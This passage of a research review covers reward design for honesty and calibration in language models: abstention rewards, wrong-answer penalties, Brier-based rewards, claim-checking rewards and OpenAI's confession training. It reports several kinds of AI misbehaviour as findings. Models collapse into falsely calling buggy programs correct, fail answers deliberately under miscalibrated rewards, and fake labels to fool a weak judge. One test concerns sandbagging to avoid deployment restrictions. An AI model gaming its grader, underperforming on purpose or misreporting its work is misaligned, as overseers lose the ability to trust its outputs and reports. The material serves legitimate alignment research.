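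Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5 7B refused 94% of the factual questions with this training and 1% without it, even though all the added problems were mathematical. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned much less. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by no more than 5 points on four tests, but by 3 to 10 points on a fifth.

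This is good evidence that the reward caused the loss of refusals. It is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucination, because nobody can answer these questions, and noticing that a problem lacks a premise is different from noticing that one doesn't know a fact, such as a poet's birthday.

### Deducting points for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. With this reward, the eight answers in the example average −0.25, so "I don't know" scores 0.25 above average and a wrong answer scores 0.75 below. A model maximising this reward should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right, the same threshold as under Kalai and colleagues' one-point penalty.

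They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are Llama 3.1 8B's averages over all four sets, with the abstentions calculated from the other two figures. In half the tests, the model also received documents found by a search.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
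| Trained for correctness only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Trained with three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| **With documents** | | | |
| Original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Trained for correctness only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Trained with three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Rewarding correctness produced the highest accuracy, but the model almost never declined to answer. When it had no documents to consult, its extra guesses added about twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. When it had documents, it made fewer errors, presumably because it got better at finding answers in them, so rewarding correctness doesn't always increase hallucination.

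The three-way reward reduced errors by more than half in both settings, though accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower than with the correctness reward. The gains carried over to the three sets of questions not used in training. On school mathematics, accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, so the model hadn't learned to refuse everything.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table gives results on CRAG with documents, along with the chance of being right above which answering pays better than abstaining:

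| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that an abstention reward of 0 works best, but their measure of success, correct answers minus wrong ones, also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm an error does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors, and that larger models lose less accuracy.

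A bare refusal doesn't help the user much. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to explain what information is missing when it refuses to answer, while maintaining its performance on answerable questions.

### When a program can check only one of the answers

In some tasks, an automatic grader can check one answer but not its opposite. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but passing tests don't prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards with this asymmetry. A model reads a program and either calls it correct, which earns b points without any check, or calls it buggy and supplies an input meant to make it fail. If the program does fail on that input, the model earns r points.

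On a faulty program, answering "correct" always earns b. If the model has a probability p of finding a suitable input, answering "buggy" earns pr on average, so the honest answer earns more on average when pr is greater than b. One of their models started with p = 0.735, so with b = 1, r would have to be more than 1.36.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no training run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. On the code task, collapse means calling at most 20% of faulty programs buggy. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because practice raised p during training. In a control condition, honest attempts received a random reward with the same average as at the start of training. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four models whose attempts were checked ended up 68 to 85% honest, while all four with random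 rewards collapsed. The outcome therefore depends on whether the reward for honest attempts rises as the model improves, as well as on the average reward at the start.

Rewarding models too heavily for finding faults led them to reject more correct programs. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs judged correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for another.

For the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the collapsed models still represented the truth. Before training, they fitted a probe on the model's activations to tell whether a conclusion followed from the given facts. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, so training had changed the models' answers without erasing the distinction. However, the probe's scores had moved so far that its original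 threshold misclassified most of the conclusions that didn't follow. Bottman and Oblomkov did not alter the activations to test what the answers depended on.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on reasoning made models more likely to call tools that were unavailable or irrelevant. Even training only on mathematics had this effect, and the related representations in the early and middle layers became unstable.

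Rewards can also come from a model's internal information. In the blog post *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, kalomaze used activations from a frozen copy of Qwen3 8B to score answers about real and invented researchers. Training on these scores made the model invent fewer biographies. In an early version, with unequal numbers of real and invented people and no limit on the score, the model also began to deny knowing real people. kalomaze fixed this by balancing the questions and aiming for the typical score of good answers instead of the highest possible score.

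### The Brier score

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. The Brier score measures the accuracy of the stated confidence q as (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term by changing q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. So the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. A measure that makes the true probability the best report is called a proper scoring rule.

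A model rewarded only by the Brier score can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) therefore adds a point for a correct answer. The reward becomes a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and q is the reported confidence. If an answer's true chance of being correct is p, reporting q = p gives the highest expected reward, p². This increases with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be correct and report its true chance.

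They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions:

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
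| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training for correctness only, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would have the same calibration error. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). So calibration error fell from 0.53 because accuracy rose, not because the model got better at judging its uncertainty.

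Adding the Brier score to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The error also fell on other subjects, but at 0.21 it was still large. The pattern was similar for a second model trained on mathematics, whose error on other subjects was 0.25, compared with 0.49 when only correctness was rewarded. When the model first learned to imitate written examples of uncertainty, the error fell to 0.18, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

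The model trained with the Brier score wrote longer responses, averaging 249 tokens against 92, because it discussed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When told to skip this discussion, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error was still only 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to discuss its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

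The model trained only for correctness still had some information about its likely errors. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72, slightly better than the Brier-trained model's stated confidence (0.69). A linear probe on the final layer reached only 0.55. These comparisons don't show whether the Brier reward changed the model's internal representations.

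### Rewards that encourage deliberate failure

If calibration counts too much relative to correctness, a model can earn more reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus twice the Brier score. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct and it honestly reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. On a question that hard, the model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

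Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested this and other rewards. These are the accuracies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
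| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the formula predicts, doubling the Brier score did proportionally the most damage on hard questions. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is reasonable when it has no idea, but it also gave up on questions it could have answered. The same reward barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another, so the formula identifies a risk but does not predict when it will occur.

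Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties for wrong answers proposed by Kalai and colleagues. In a hypothetical exam, the model states its confidence c, and an examiner then draws a threshold t at random. If c is below t, the answer counts as an abstention. Otherwise it earns 1 point if correct and loses t/(1 − t) points if wrong. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often, with density 2(1 − t), the average score equals Damani and colleagues' reward. If all thresholds are equally likely, a correct answer earns c on average and a wrong one earns c + log(1 − c).

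The version with equally likely thresholds penalizes extreme overconfidence much more than Damani and colleagues' reward does. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under their reward. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by how much overconfidence each should produce, and the trained models' overconfidence mostly followed this ranking. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

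Under none of these eight rewards can a model earn more reward by failing deliberately, but accuracy sometimes suffered anyway. With equally likely thresholds, the Qwen model correctly answered 33.1% of the easiest problems in one mathematics set, compared with 53.1% with the correctness reward. The main comparisons use test questions from the same datasets as the training, so they provide little evidence about performance on new subjects.

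### Three training methods on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3 4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. The data covered seven tasks and included questions about whether an answer was correct. They measured the model's confidence as the probability of the chosen label on classification tasks, and as the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct on other tasks.

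| | Accuracy | AUC of confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The abstract states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. However, both reduced calibration error, and only DPO made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it.

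Supervised fine-tuning has an advantage here because its loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label, is itself a proper scoring rule. If 70% of similar answers are labelled correct, the loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%, whereas a simple reward for choosing the right label is highest when the model always says "Yes". The results for Tulu 3, where fine-tuning quadrupled confident errors, are consistent with this because ordinary example answers don't teach a model how often it is right.

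Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with a school mathematics dataset reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The main comparison used the same seven tasks for training and testing, so it doesn't show whether the improved calibration carries over to other subjects.

### Fact-checking long answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model split each long answer into claims and check them against source documents. The answer earned 1 point if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise. It could lose up to 0.2 points for giving too little information, and another 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text.

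This reward favours answers with fewer claims. Suppose each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right. An answer with 20 claims is entirely correct 36% of the time, and one with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time. Even if the short answer loses the full 0.2 points for lack of detail, it averages 0.57 points, compared with 0.36 for the long one.

Both models they trained did make fewer claims. For Qwen3 4B, multiplying the number of claims by their accuracy gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer:

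| Test | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Biographies (FactScore) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Other factual topics (LongFact) | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

On biographies, the trained model gave more true information and far less false information. On the other two tests, it dropped about three true claims for every false one it removed. That tradeoff may suit a medical reference, but someone who wanted a full summary of a document would lose a lot of accurate information.

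The share of entirely correct biography answers rose from 5% to 44%. Much of this increase probably came from refusals, because Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as correct, and the trained model declined about 30% of these questions. The same training also included short questions, with 0.1 points for declining to answer. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and correct ones rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On competition mathematics, one of the two models improved considerably, while Qwen's score was unchanged on one year's problems and fell by 2.5 points on another's.

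### Rewarding honest confessions

Confession training adds a second output with its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model writes a "confession" in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

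In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even where the counts are wrong, which can fool a judge that is bad at counting. The model writes in its confession that the letter didn't meet the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess must be higher. If the model misbehaved in 40% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those.

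Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting a fault is often the easiest way to earn the second reward, which is for the confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then earns more reward on average. A false confession might also trick the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, so an honest confession earns more if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time. OpenAI tested this by training a model's answers and confessions against a weak judge. The model increasingly tricked the judge with its answers, while its rate of confessing failures rose to nearly 100%.

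A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that confession training works only when the model admits something. If the model reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report is as hard as checking the answer. The training might therefore fail with a model that can predict which false denials will succeed.

A more basic limit is that confessions can expose bluffing but are unlikely to expose sincere factual errors. OpenAI found that almost all the faults that confessions missed occurred when the model was confused or didn't detect its mistake. For example, a model that has learned the wrong birthday for someone is unlikely to flag that date as an error.

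Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training, on tests unlike the training data. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit failing an objective. Results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it was trying to avoid a restriction on its deployment. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to use its internal activations when it confesses, but they had not yet tested whether it reports more accurately on its own answers than on another model's.

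Of the methods in this section, only correctness rewards are clearly documented in the training of current models, such as DeepSeek's V4. The studies of three-way, Brier and fact-checking rewards were research experiments on open models. OpenAI calls its confession work a proof of concept, and Barak and colleagues propose extending it to all of the company's production reinforcement learning.
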